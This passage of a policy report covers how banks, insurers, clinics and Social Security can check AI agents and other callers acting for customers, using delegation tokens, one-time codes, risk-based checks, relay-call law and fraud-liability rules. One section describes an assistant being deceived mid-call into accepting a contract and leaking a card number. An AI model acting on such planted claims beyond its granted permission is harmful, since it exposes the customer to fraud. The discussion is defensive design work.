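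Delegation is harder to check when the delegate passes the job to another party. Someone who adds AgentPhone to Anthropic's Claude has two companies between herself and the clerk, and Meta passed some of its users' calls to human contractors. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that each handover should be able to narrow the permission but never widen it, and finds no deployed standard for checking a whole chain. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes one in which each party adds a signed block to the token, and the check fails if any block claims more permission than the one before it. The system rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's own tests.

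A phone call can often avoid this difficulty. South finds that existing standards work well when the user is available and one organisation both issues and checks the permission. If Hallam's bank issues the credential itself, it doesn't need a worldwide system for recognising agents. But she then needs a separate credential for each institution, as an attorney with an LPA does.

### What is in use and what is a draft

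Otsuka and colleagues compared the main standards in April 2026. The table draws on their comparison and on Prakash's, and adds the payment schemes.

| Work | What it does | State |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Gives a program limited access to a user's account | In wide use; handles one step of delegation well |
| SPIFFE | Proves which program is running, but not what it may do | In use inside large companies |
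| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects AI models to outside tools and data | In wide use; OAuth checks are optional |
| OpenID Foundation white paper (2025) | Recommends explicit delegation | Advice, not a standard |
| Four IETF drafts (2026) | Cover parts of agent identity | Drafts |
| NIST concept paper | Names five areas to work on | No guidance on implementation |
| Google's AP2 and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (2025) | Let shops check an agent's purchases or web requests | Published specifications |
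| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Lets approved agents make card payments | In use |

The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) writes the internet's technical standards, but anyone can submit a draft to it. When Prakash reviewed the four drafts in March, the most comprehensive, called AIMS, still had a "TODO" in place of its security rules. Another binds an agent's identity to its owner's, which is close to what a clerk needs to know. The drafts may have advanced since.

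Payment companies have gone further, probably because a card payment is much easier to describe exactly than a conversation. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses signed "mandates". A customer who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. A customer who won't be present signs one in advance that sets limits, such as two concert tickets for at most $200. Under Visa's protocol, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, which helps the shop tell it from a hostile bot. Neither scheme's announcement is evidence of wide use, since shops may not check the signatures.

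Meena Athinathan, a banking consultant at Cognizant, told the same American Banker conference as Ward that a bank must confirm that it has the right human and the right agent, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. Tokens can confirm the first three but not the customer's intention. AP2's mandate for an exact basket comes closest to confirming intention, because the customer has seen what she is agreeing to. Robinhood, the American brokerage, limits the damage if an agent gets the intention wrong. It keeps the agent's money in a separate account and lets customers set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap.

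### Carrying a credential into a phone call

These standards assume that one computer is sending data to another, but on a phone call the agent speaks to a person. Prakash's tokens grow by 340 to 380 bytes with each delegation, and 350 bytes is about 470 characters of text. At two characters a second, an agent would need nearly four minutes to read those characters aloud, and one misheard character would invalidate the signature.

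Speaking a credential aloud also removes its protection against theft. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a credential that works once, for one exact payment, and only for the session that received it. (They work for ChainIT, which sells the system.) A computer can enforce the session limit by having the agent prove that it holds a secret key. A clerk can't check that proof by ear, so a spoken credential is as easy to steal as a code word.

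There are three plausible ways round this.

The institution stores the full permission in its own system and gives the customer a short one-time code that points to it, like the code for a lasting power of attorney. The agent reads the code out or enters it on the keypad. This works on any phone line and needs no new standard, but anyone who has the code can use it.

**A signed statement attached to the call.** The company that runs the assistant could send a signed statement with the call, as phone companies already do to vouch for the number. The clerk's screen could then show the principal, the delegate and the scope before anyone spoke. But older equipment along the way could drop the statement, as it drops phone companies' signatures. The institution's phone system would also have to understand the statement, and there is no settled standard for what it should contain.

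**Transfer to a digital channel.** The clerk or phone menu sends the agent to a web service where it can present an ordinary token, and the conversation continues with a reference number or ends there. Or the clerk's software sends a prompt to Hallam's app while the agent waits. The OpenID Foundation has a standard for these prompts. Otsuka and colleagues object that these prompts can't keep up with agents that act without a person watching, but a ten-minute call can easily wait for one approval. Both versions give the strongest proof, but neither works for a clinic that has only a phone and a diary.

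### One disputed bill

The code is the easiest method to adopt, but it can prevent only some problems. Suppose Ruth Hallam's electricity supplier charged her $412 for October, about three times the usual amount, and she wants her assistant to dispute the bill.

1. Hallam opens the supplier's app, selects the October bill and chooses to let someone else call about it.
2. The app lists what the delegate will be able to do: hear the details of this bill, explain what is wrong and open a dispute. She enters her assistant's name and confirms with her fingerprint.
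3. The supplier stores this permission, which lasts for one call or until the end of the next day. The app shows her an eight-digit code and the number to ring.
4. She gives both to her assistant.
5. The assistant rings the supplier, says that it is an AI calling for her, and keys in her account number and the code.
6. The supplier's system finds the permission, cancels the code and gives the clerk a screen with the October bill and a button for opening a dispute.
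7. The clerk discusses the bill with the assistant and opens the dispute.
8. The app tells Hallam what the clerk did.

Keying in the code avoids the risk of misheard digits. Misheard words caused many of the failures when Fang and colleagues tested agents.

The length of the code matters because an agent can call repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 customers have live codes. If the supplier used six digits and asked for nothing else, one guess in 1,000 would match somebody's code. A thief's agent making 1,000 calls with one guess each would have a 63 percent chance of at least one match, and the calls would cost about $700 at the earlier estimate of 70 cents each. With eight digits, one guess in 100,000 would match. Requiring the account number as well cuts the chance to one in 100 million, because the guess then has to match one particular customer's code. The LPA website gets the same kind of protection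 by asking for the donor's surname.

#### A stolen code

A thief might find the code in Hallam's messages, or get it by phoning her and posing as the supplier. If he also has her account number and calls before her assistant does, he can hear the details of the October bill and open a dispute about it. He can't change her phone number, see other bills or have a refund sent to his own account, because the permission doesn't include those actions and the clerk's screen doesn't offer them. When her assistant calls, the system alerts the supplier that someone has already used the code. By contrast, a thief who has her birth date can keep using it for the rest of her life, and she would have no way of knowing.

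The code shows only that someone created it in Hallam's app and that the caller has it. It doesn't identify the caller as her assistant, whatever name she entered. Without the fingerprint in step 2, an assistant that can operate apps on her phone could create codes for itself, with any scope. A thief might also talk Hallam through creating a code for a more dangerous request, and then the description on the screen is her last protection.

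#### An agent misled during the call

Suppose the clerk, who earns commission, offers to settle the dispute if the assistant accepts a two-year contract. Or suppose the clerk says Hallam agreed to the contract last week, and the assistant believes it. As Zhou and Zhang (2026) put it in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, information that an agent picks up during a task can influence its decisions without giving it any authority. The assistant's "yes" therefore shouldn't bind Hallam to a contract that her permission didn't cover, and the supplier's system shouldn't let the clerk enter one. This limit holds even if the assistant has poor judgement, because the supplier's software enforces it.

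Limiting an assistant's scope doesn't prevent bad decisions within that scope. If the permission had included settling the dispute, the assistant might have accepted a $20 credit for a $270 error. Opening a dispute is fairly harmless, but settling one gives something up, so the supplier could let the assistant open disputes and could send any offer to Hallam's app. Otherwise Hallam may be responsible for the mistake, as she would be under Grok Bot's terms.

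A credential also limits what the supplier does but not what the assistant tells it. An assistant with access to Hallam's mailbox might give the clerk her card number if asked. If the assistant had taken the phone number from a fraudulent advertisement, it would be giving her card number to a thief, who could also use the code at the real supplier. Showing the supplier's phone number next to the code makes the assistant less likely to call a fraudulent one.

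#### The cost of narrow permission

Once Hallam has opened the app and found the bill, she should handle a simple dispute by pressing a "dispute" button herself. The code is worth the trouble when someone has to wait on hold, explain a faulty meter or answer questions, or when the institution's app doesn't offer the action she wants.

A sensible compromise would be to give her assistant standing permission to ask questions and require a new code for anything that changes the account. Standing permission for all billing matters for a year, much like the permission a regular mandate at Nationwide gives for everyday banking, would save her effort, but it would also give a thief or an agent acting in error a year to use it. Asking her to approve every step would also be unsafe. South expects people to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex.

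### Should institutions take these calls?

US health insurers have published the clearest policies. Doctors' offices call them about claims and patients' coverage, and some now use AI agents to do it. Most of these agents work for businesses, so the policies are only an indirect guide to how a bank should treat a customer's personal AI assistant.

#### Refusing them

Fidelis Care (2026), a New York insurer, told doctors' offices in April that it can't accept calls from AI or other automated systems for any inquiry. Its staff may verify patient information only with a live person, and it points callers to its website for the same information. It posted the policy again in July.

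The best argument for refusing agents is that any clerk can apply the rule today. No standard yet lets a clerk check an agent's permission, and disclosing a medical record cannot be undone. Agents can also call in numbers that no human office could match, taking up staff time that patients need. Mills reports a similar view among bank executives, who expect customers to want these agents but think it is too risky to be permissive for now.

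But refusing AI agents stops only those that admit they are AI, and a detector for the others would also cut off people who speak with a synthetic voice. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, in which organisations lost an average of $3 million a year in revenue by blocking legitimate bots. Darwinium has a commercial interest in that figure, which probably has little bearing on phone calls.

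Cigna Healthcare (2026) has a milder rule. It complained of "unapproved bot calls" that reached its staff without proper authentication, and now disconnects callers who don't give at least one of a tax number, a member number or a reason for calling. A calling agent can give a reason by choosing "claims" from a menu as easily as a person can, so the rule will mostly remove badly built bots.

#### Accepting them with credentials

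Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas' *Information regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) calls* asks doctors' offices to register the AI companies that call on their behalf and to file a copy of each contract, so that the insurer's staff can validate the caller. But the insurer counts these calls against an incentive it offers offices for using its electronic services.

Fidelis and Blue Cross work under the same federal health privacy law, so the law apparently doesn't require insurers to refuse calls from agents. The strongest argument for accepting them is that it gives developers a reason to build agents that announce themselves and present credentials. The institution also learns which calls come from agents, and can cut off one company's agents without blocking all of them.

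Registration suits a doctor's office that uses one AI supplier all year, but not personal assistants, because a company like Google would have to reach an agreement with every clinic and electricity company in the country. It also favours established firms. Infinitus, which has sold AI calls to health insurers since 2019, says insurers who refuse other agents still take its calls, partly because of its long relationships with them. A code that the customer creates would let a new company's assistant compete on equal terms.

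#### Sending them elsewhere

A digital channel can check a token exactly, limit an agent to the listed actions and log everything, without taking up a clerk's time. According to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, Morgan Stanley is opening its systems for managing employee share plans to some corporate clients' own agents through MCP, and plans to extend this to all 3,400 such clients by next year. Mills reports that the bank has also begun blocking outside agents from its platforms. The two policies are consistent, because the bank admits agents where it controls the terms and blocks them where they would use a person's login.

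Personal customers have fewer such channels. Most banks have authorized read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, according to Mills. That would let Hallam's assistant look up her balance but not dispute a charge. If a bank bars her assistant from its website, gives it no other digital channel and refuses its calls, the assistant can act only by impersonating her.

An institution can start accepting these callers before it builds any new system. Hallam can call her clinic herself, pass its usual checks and tell the receptionist which assistant will call, the one thing it may ask about and when the permission ends, much as taxpayers give the IRS their consent by phone. The receptionist records this in Hallam's file and gives her a code word for the assistant to repeat. An AI that calls without the code word gets only what the clinic would tell any stranger, such as its opening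 hours and address.

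## Choosing the check by what the request can damage

An institution can decide how much proof a request needs before it considers who or what is calling. A clinic that tells any stranger its opening hours has no reason to find out whether the caller is a machine, but its receptionist should hesitate before reading out a test result, whoever is calling.

Choosing the check by the request works better than sorting callers first, because a thief can change how he appears on the phone but has much less choice about what to ask for. To steal a pension by phone, he must move the payments to an account he controls, and to steal a login, he must get a password or device changed. Institutions should therefore apply checks when a caller requests one of these changes. Ruth Hallam and her assistant would then face the same check for the same request, so neither would gain by hiding that a machine is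 calling.

The circumstances of the call still matter because they affect how likely the request is to be false. If Hallam's number moved to a new SIM card yesterday, her bank should be warier of a payment request today, whether a person or a program makes it.

### The rule

An institution should add a check to a kind of request when

chance the request is false × loss if it is × share nobody can recover > cost of the check

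The chance is the one that remains after the checks staff already make. The loss includes what customers and strangers lose, since a bank that counts only its own money may ignore a customer's emptied account. Insurance doesn't count as recovery, because it moves the loss to someone else. The cost includes staff time, callers' time and the harm to genuine callers whom the check turns away.

Suppose one in 2,000 requests to pay a new payee is false, each false one costs £8,000, and the bank can recover a quarter. Each false request then causes a permanent loss of £6,000, an average of £3 per request. A callback that costs less than £3 is worth making for every request.

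Whether the callback costs less depends largely on how many honest customers miss it. Six minutes of a clerk's time at £15 an hour is £1.50. If one genuine customer in 100 misses the callback and loses £50 through a late bill or a trip to a branch, that adds an average of 50p per call, for a total of £2. If five in 100 miss it, the total is £4, and the bank should look for a check its customers find easier.

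If agents made false requests ten times as common, the amount at risk would be about £30 a call, and even a clumsy check would save more than it cost. Nobody has measured such a rise in false requests made by phone to institutions. Benda cites a survey in which 14 large banks identified 150 percent more bank-impersonation scams in 2025 than in 2024. A rise of that size would increase the amount at risk from £3 to £7.50 a call, but those scams mostly deceived customers, not clerks. The amount at risk per call also depends on the share of requests that are false, not their number, so it would stay at £3 if honest assistants made genuine requests ten times as common too.

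Most institutions don't know what share of their requests are false, but they can calculate the share at which a check breaks even. With £6,000 at stake and a check that costs £2, that is one request in 3,000. Judging whether fraud is rarer than that may be easier for a bank manager than estimating the rate itself. Goldstein and Sattar's figure of one suspicious call in 750 would imply an expected loss of £8 per request, though it counts alarms on calls of every kind.

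The arithmetic assumes that the check stops every false request. If the check stops only 80 percent, it is worth £2.40 in the example. The arithmetic also uses averages, which suit a bank that handles a million requests but not a charity that would close if it lost £8,000. Such a charity should treat the loss as larger than £8,000.

An institution can reduce the damage instead of adding a check. If holding payments to new payees for a day let the bank recover three-quarters of the money, the amount at risk would fall from £3 to £1, and the £2 callback would no longer be worth making on every request. However, the hold would delay some customers who need to pay the same day.

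### Requests that open the way to others

When a caller asks to register a new contact number, the check should depend on the loss the change makes possible later. The change causes no immediate loss, so judged by that alone it would need no check, which is how the clerk in the opening example treated it.

Suppose one request in 400 to change a contact number is false. This rate is higher than for payments because honest customers seldom change their number, while thieves often need to. If half of those impostors go on to take £8,000 each, and the bank recovers a quarter of it, each request puts an average of £7.50 at risk, more than a payment request does. Changing the number also sends any later callback to the impostor.

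The bank can break this link by keeping the old number for codes and callbacks for a month and notifying the customer at that number and at her old address. A clerk could then accept the new number on the call. A customer who has really lost her phone still needs a faster route.

Requests to change a postal or email address, raise a payment limit, add a delegate or remove a fraud alert deserve the same treatment. So do requests to hear recent transactions, because a fraudster who knows them can call the customer and pose as her bank. Sometimes the danger comes from two requests together, as when a caller changed both the Nebraska woman's address and her bank account. Clerks who each handle one request may not see the pattern, so the institution's software should hold the second change when it comes soon after the first.

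### Five institutions

The table applies the rule to five organisations. "Confirm first" means confirming through an independent channel or with a credential that has the right scope. The last column lists requests that staff shouldn't complete during any phone conversation, however convincing the caller is.

| Institution | Settle on the call | Confirm first | Take off the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
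| Bank | General questions, freezing a card, reports of fraud | Account details, payments to new payees, unfreezing a card | Adding a login device; a new number that replaces the old one at once |
| IT help desk | Fault reports, how-to questions | Password resets for ordinary staff | New login devices; any reset for an administrator |
| Benefits office | General questions, starting a claim | A new bank account, a new address | A new bank account soon after a new address |
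| Charity with two staff | Donations, event bookings, small emergency aid | A grantee's new bank details, larger aid | Urgent transfers on a trustee's word |
| Restaurant | Bookings and ordinary orders, from people or agents | Large catering orders | Refunds to a different card |

A bank can easily confirm most requests through its app or the phone number on file. Confirmation won't reveal that a scammer has coached the customer, and Benda notes that some customers have been told to lie to the bank about why they are paying. For large payments to new payees, a clerk therefore has to ask about the payment's purpose as well as the caller's identity, and a day's delay gives the customer time to talk to someone else.

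At an IT help desk, most of the expected loss comes from rare disasters. If one reset in 10,000 is fraudulent and one fraudulent reset in 1,000 leads to a £300 million shutdown like the one at Marks and Spencer, the expected loss is £30 per reset. Both rates are guesses, but halving both would still leave £7.50, more than the cost of a callback to the number in the staff directory. A manager who recognises the employee on a video call can also help, but given what happened at Arup, the technician should ring the manager. Administrators should receive a new device only in person or after a second administrator approves it.

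A benefits office faces smaller losses per call, but the victim may be living on the payment. The office can start a claim by phone because it will check the claim before paying. A request to pay into a new bank account needs confirmation, and if it follows a change of address, it needs stronger verification than a phone call can provide. The US Social Security Administration's experience shows why that shouldn't automatically mean a visit to an office.

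The charity has no fraud team and may have only one person in the building. When a caller says that a grantee has changed banks, a colleague who didn't take the call should ring the number in the grant agreement. If that colleague is on holiday, the change can wait until the next payment run. Emergency aid is harder to check because new applicants have no number on file. Suppose one applicant in 20 is lying. The average loss on a £40 food voucher is then £2, less than the £5 cost of a 20-minute check, so the charity should send the voucher without one. The average loss on a £600 rent payment is £30, so the charity should find the landlord's details independently and pay the landlord directly.

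A restaurant should take most calls without verifying the caller. If one booking in 100 is false and an empty table costs £40, the expected loss is 40p per booking, which is less than a callback would cost. An AI agent booking a table for someone therefore needs no credential. A £600 catering order with a 1 in 200 chance of being false has an expected loss of £3. A deposit by card link costs the restaurant only pennies, so it is worth requiring for these orders. Refunds should go back to the card that paid, so that callers gain nothing by lying about which card it was.

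### What happened at Social Security

The table assumes that callers can prove who they are in some way other than by phone. Many people call because they don't have a smartphone, can't use the website or can't easily travel. For them, a stricter check can have the same effect as refusing their request. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has faced this problem nationwide since 2025 and has reversed its policy several times.

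On 18 March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that from the end of the month people could no longer complete a benefit claim or change their bank details by phone. They would have to use an online account or visit an office (*Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported the same day that staff had estimated in an internal memo that the new checks would send 75,000 to 85,000 more people a week to offices. The National Federation of the Blind objected in its *Letter to the Social Security Administration Regarding Recent and Proposed Policy Changes* that many blind and older people struggle with the website, and that the agency was closing offices and cutting staff at the same time.

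In the March announcement, SSA also promised to process all bank changes within one business day. It had been holding online changes for 30 days, which gave victims time to notice.

Later that month the agency said that, starting on 14 April, it would exempt claims for disability insurance, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025). By that date, ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports, SSA had decided to take every kind of claim by phone, using software to pick out suspicious ones and sending only those applicants to an office.

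*SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reports that the software flagged fewer than 1 percent of more than 110,000 phone claims as at all suspicious, and found a high probability of fraud in two. The three-day hold for the check had slowed retirement claims by 25 percent, and SSA dropped it in May. The rule leads to the same decision, because even if each false claim caused an unrecoverable loss of $20,000, two in 110,000 would put 36 cents at risk per claim.

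Bank changes were a different matter, and SSA kept the stricter check for them. Since late April 2025 a caller has needed a one-time code. The process, described in the Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), runs as follows:

1. The caller tells the automated system that she wants to change her bank account. It tells her she will need a code and puts her in a queue for a return call.
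2. A member of staff rings her and gives or sends her a link.
3. She signs in to her online SSA account with a password and a further proof, and generates an eight-digit code that lasts three hours.
4. She reads out the code, staff check it, and she can then change the account.

Callers prove their identity through their online account. The return call isn't a callback in the strict sense, because callers can supply a different number for it. Someone without an account has to ask their bank to make the change, go to an office or create an account.

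In July 2025 SSA planned to start requiring the code on 18 August for four more requests: changing an address, checking a claim's status, and getting a tax statement or a benefits letter. It estimated that 3.4 million people a year would go to offices instead of phoning. In Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security plans new restrictions for its phone line, citing fraud* (2025), Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official now at the think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, said she knew of no evidence that these tasks carried significant fraud risks. Staff wondered who would serve the extra visitors, since the agency had moved about 1,000 office workers to the phones.

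The agency backed down within two weeks. AARP's *SSA Drops Proposed Restrictions on Some Phone Services* credits AARP's campaign on behalf of older Americans. Government Executive (2025) reports that the 31 July filing removed the requirements to use the code and to visit an office if it failed. The Social Security Administration's *Coming Soon* (2025) describes the code as an optional way to speed up a call. As of March 2026, SSA required it only for changes to bank details.

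The July plan required the same check for very different requests. Confirming that a claim is pending does little damage, and SSA can mail a tax statement to the address on file. The Nebraska theft shows that an address change is riskier than Romig allowed, but SSA could deal with most of that risk without sending anyone to an office by notifying the old address and putting a hold on any bank change that follows.

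### What the fraud figures measure

People on both sides of the dispute quoted accurate figures that were shares of different things.

| Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 2 in 110,000 | Phone claims for benefits in spring 2025 that were very probably fraudulent |
| Less than 0.01 percent | All benefit money that goes astray through bank changes |
| About 40 percent | Bank-change frauds that involve a call to SSA |
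| About 1 in 190 | Bank changes by staff on the national phone line in late 2023 that misdirected a benefit |

The 40 percent figure circulated as the share of calls that were fraudulent, an error that Fortune (2025) corrected. The figure of less than 0.01 percent comes from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices*, which uses it to argue that SSA had no good reason to restrict bank changes. But most people who receive benefits don't change banks in a given year, so including their payments makes the fraud rate look tiny however risky the changes are. SSA needs to know what share of bank changes are false to decide whether to check them. The one in 190 figure is a rough estimate from the auditors' figures.

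The average victim in that estimate lost about $1,850, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General calculated that 89 percent of the money was still missing in April 2025. That puts nearly $9 at risk on each change.

On the other side, the agency's estimates for a year are:

- 528,626 people change their bank account by phone with the code.
- 26,343 try the code and fail.
- 2,084,532 drop out and use another route, about 79 percent of the total.

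The Social Security Administration values a customer's time at $23.47 an hour. By its figures, a call with a code takes 11 minutes including the wait, or $4.30, and another route takes 32 minutes, or $12.52. Staff also spend four minutes longer on each person who uses another route, which adds about $2.30 at the pay rate in the agency's *Supporting Statement for my Social Security*. So each person who can't use the code costs about $10.50 more than one who can, which is above the $9 at risk. That excludes travel, which the agency counts in another filing. Two hours of travel would add $47.

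These figures are rough. SSA assumes the office waiting time for all 2.08 million, though many presumably used the website or their bank instead. The $9 leaves out victims whose cases didn't fit the auditors' pattern, and a month without income can hurt far more than the dollar amount suggests. Still, the code looks like a good check for callers who can use it but a burdensome one for those who can't. They need an easier check, but going back to birth dates would bring back the old losses.

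An agency spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW in May 2025 that the new tools for bank changes had saved an estimated $19.9 million, after more than 20,000 Social Security numbers failed a check in four weeks. The claimed savings are nine times what the auditors estimated was misdirected through the national line in a whole quarter. The tools may have covered other calls too, and fraud may have grown, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the people who failed were who they said they were.

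SSA's supporting evidence was that up to 72 percent of the people whose requests it flagged didn't try again. Thieves who fail the check give up, but so do 80-year-olds who can't set up an online account. If an institution counts abandoned requests as prevented frauds, its check will seem more effective the harder it is for customers to use.

### Relay calls and synthetic voices

People who can't phone in the usual way can use a telecommunications relay service, which connects them through an intermediary. The Mid-Atlantic ADA Center describes the original form, in which an operator reads aloud what a deaf caller types and types back the reply. In video relay, the caller signs and an interpreter speaks. In speech-to-speech relay, a trained operator repeats the words of a caller whose speech others find hard to understand.

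The clerk therefore hears someone else's voice, which may not match the customer's age or sex and which pauses while people type or sign. A voice check will fail, and a clerk listening for signs of fraud will hear several. But the customer is the principal. She chooses every word, and the operator can't agree to anything for her.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), US businesses open to the public must answer relay calls "in the same manner" as other calls. The Code's *Telecommunications* section puts the same duty on state and local public bodies and requires their automated phone menus to work with relay. The Department of Justice says in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations* that it banned refusing or disconnecting these calls because phone systems or employees were failing to take a high proportion of them.

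This rule doesn't cover every organisation. In a letter about a manufacturer that refused relay calls, the Department of Justice called the refusal unjustified but wasn't sure that the law covered manufacturers. The law does list restaurants. The National Association of the Deaf (2020) notes exceptions for genuine private clubs, religious organisations and certain web-only businesses, so a church charity may have no legal duty under this rule.

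A bank that treats a relay call like any other can make the same checks, such as asking for a code or calling the customer back through relay. It can't reasonably insist on a voiceprint, since the voice isn't the customer's, and it can't hang up just because an operator is on the line.

In the 2000s, fraudsters used internet text relay to order goods with stolen cards, and some shops reacted by refusing relay calls. The FCC instead tightened user registration. The current rules, in the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), require text relay companies to collect each user's name and address and to verify them by reasonable means, such as a postcard or an identity check on camera. Video relay companies must also collect a birth date and the last four digits of a Social Security number, and a central database checks the user's identity. These checks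 show that the user is entitled to relay, but the bank still has to establish that she is Ruth Hallam.

In the same document, the FCC proposes rules on using automatic speech recognition and advanced text-to-speech in text relay. A legitimate relay call could then sound exactly like a call from an AI agent, even though a person is typing every sentence. A bank that hangs up on synthetic voices would cut off relay users whom the law protects.

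People who speak through a device have a similar problem but no operator to explain it. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may type into a tablet that speaks in a stock voice or in a clone of their own voice, recorded earlier. Software that detects synthetic speech will flag them on every call. US rules bar businesses from imposing criteria that "tend to" screen out disabled people, according to guidance reproduced on the accessibility website Corada. A business can defend such a criterion if it is necessary for the service, but a bank would struggle to show that it must refuse all synthetic voices when a callback or an app prompt would protect the account better.

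The law is less clear for a deaf customer who would rather call through an ordinary AI assistant than a relay service. The duty to answer calls in the same manner as any others covers established relay services, not consumer assistants. Refusing every calling agent, as the insurer Fidelis Care does, may still screen out some disabled people. Choosing the check by the request avoids the question in most cases, because a restaurant takes bookings from anyone and a bank asks everyone to confirm a new payee.

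### Remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to offer a second route and include it in the cost of the check. Suppose a new check takes £1 worth of time from 95 customers in 100, and the other five can't use it and lose £80 each in travel and missed work. The average cost is £4.95, so the check fails the rule when £3 is at risk. If staff can help those five by another route at £15 each, the average falls to £1.70 and the check passes.

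For a benefits office, one such route is to call the number that was on file before the request, send a notice to the old address and hold the change for one payment cycle. Ten minutes of staff time at SSA's pay rate costs about $5.70, below the $9 at risk. This won't help someone whose bank has closed the old account, because that account has to stay open for another month. SSA also lets customers ask their own bank to send the change. This costs the agency very little, and many people live nearer to a bank branch than to an SSA office. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that six million older Americans live more than 45 miles' travel from their SSA office.

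Exceptions need as much care as the main check. SSA lets managers waive the code in cases of "dire need", when the caller can neither generate one nor reach an office. Staff then ask personal questions instead, which the agency concedes are less effective against fraud. This gives impostors a reason to claim hardship. If staff used the callback, notice and hold instead, the same callers would still get help, and impostors would gain less by claiming hardship. Managers could keep the power to release an urgent payment sooner.

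Some people will need a video or home appointment. If 5 percent of the 2.08 million who don't complete the code each year needed a 45-minute appointment, staff time would cost about $2.7 million a year, before travel. By comparison, the auditors estimated that about $2 million from a single quarter's phone changes was still missing. Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) reports that SSA has sent mobile teams to remote parts of Alaska, but gives no cost. It also reports that callers to the national number waited 5.6 minutes on average in fiscal 2026, nearly 80 percent less than two years earlier. Shorter waits also save customers time on every callback and second attempt.

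Other remedies cost little. A customer who uses relay or a speech device can ask the institution to note this on her account in advance, along with how she prefers to confirm requests, so that clerks expect the pauses. She can also confirm through an app prompt or a typed code, without speaking. A typed conversation that takes five minutes longer costs about £1.25 in clerk time. Where the stronger check is also quicker, customers will choose it without being forced to. SSA says its optional code saves three minutes a call, worth about $1.70 in staff time.

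Institutions also need to count the genuine callers they turn away, because the rule depends on that number and few publish it. Each month they could pick 200 abandoned requests at random and write to the customers, at an address on file before the request, to ask whether they had made it. At 20 minutes a case and SSA's pay rate, this would cost about $2,300 a month. Some customers won't answer, and a thief may have changed the address earlier, but even partial results would help to distinguish thieves from genuine customers among the callers a check stopped.

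## Who pays when a false caller is believed

An institution deciding whether a check is worth its cost should count its customers' losses as well as its own, but it will do so reliably only if it has to cover them. Who bears the loss from a fraudulent payment depends mostly on whether the customer authorised it.

### Who made the payment

Suppose a thief phones Ruth Hallam's bank, gets it to replace her mobile number with his, uses the codes sent to his phone to sign in to her account and sends himself $4,000. Hallam neither made nor agreed to the payment, so it is unauthorised. Under Regulation E, the US rules on consumers' electronic transfers, the bank bears nearly all of the loss. She loses at most $50 if she reports the theft of her login details within two business days of discovering it. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, or more if she hasn't reported it within 60 days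 of the bank sending the statement that shows the payment.

Now suppose the thief phones Hallam, says he works for her bank, and persuades her to send the $4,000 to a "safe" account. Because she made the payment herself, the law treats it as authorised, and a US bank usually owes her nothing. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) describes how Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer, lost $390,000 to a scam that involved gold coins and a fake bill for antivirus software. PNC says it had no obligation to step in. A state judge has let Maas's lawsuit go ahead, but a federal judge dismissed a similar suit by a Texas man who said Citibank had ignored warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*.

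Victims can find it hard to tell the two categories apart. If the false bank employee gets Hallam to read out a code and then makes the payment himself, the official commentary on Regulation E treats the code as stolen, and the bank bears the loss. If he talks her through making the same payment, she bears the loss.

### The American gap for phone calls

The thief who had Hallam's number replaced made the payment online. If he had instead asked the clerk to send the money, Regulation E probably wouldn't protect her. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, doesn't cover transfers that begin in a phone conversation with bank staff, unless they are part of a plan for regular transfers. In *Kashanchi v. Texas Commerce Medical Bank* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this exception to a customer who said someone else had phoned the bank and had $4,900 moved out of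 her account.

Such cases fall under state law, chiefly Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law the states have adopted. Article 4A mostly governs large business transfers, and it normally requires the bank to refund a payment its customer never ordered. But the customer bears the loss if she and the bank had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. She can still recover the money by proving that the thief didn't get in through her staff, her systems or information she controlled.

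A judge decides what is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks do. In 2009, online thieves took about $589,000 from Patco Construction, a builder in Maine. Its bank asked security questions for every transfer above one dollar, which gave spyware on Patco's computers more chances to capture the answers. The bank also ignored signs that the payments were unusual. In 2012 an appeals court found the procedure unreasonable. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that lost $440,000 in another online theft, had to bear the loss because it had turned down its bank's offer to require two employees for every payment.

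A bank that accepted a birth date as proof of a caller's identity would have trouble defending that procedure now. A 2022 revision of Article 4A, which most states have adopted, also says that requiring an order to come from a known phone number isn't by itself a security procedure.

The New York attorney general, Letitia James, is trying to bring online wire transfers under the stricter federal rules through a 2024 lawsuit alleging that Citibank failed to protect customers from online fraud. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire* (2025) explains that courts had long decided such cases under Article 4A. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) exempts wire transfers, but Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a district judge held that the exemption doesn't rule out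 liability for the payment order that takes money out of a consumer's account. Citibank appealed, arguing that the exemption covers the whole transfer.

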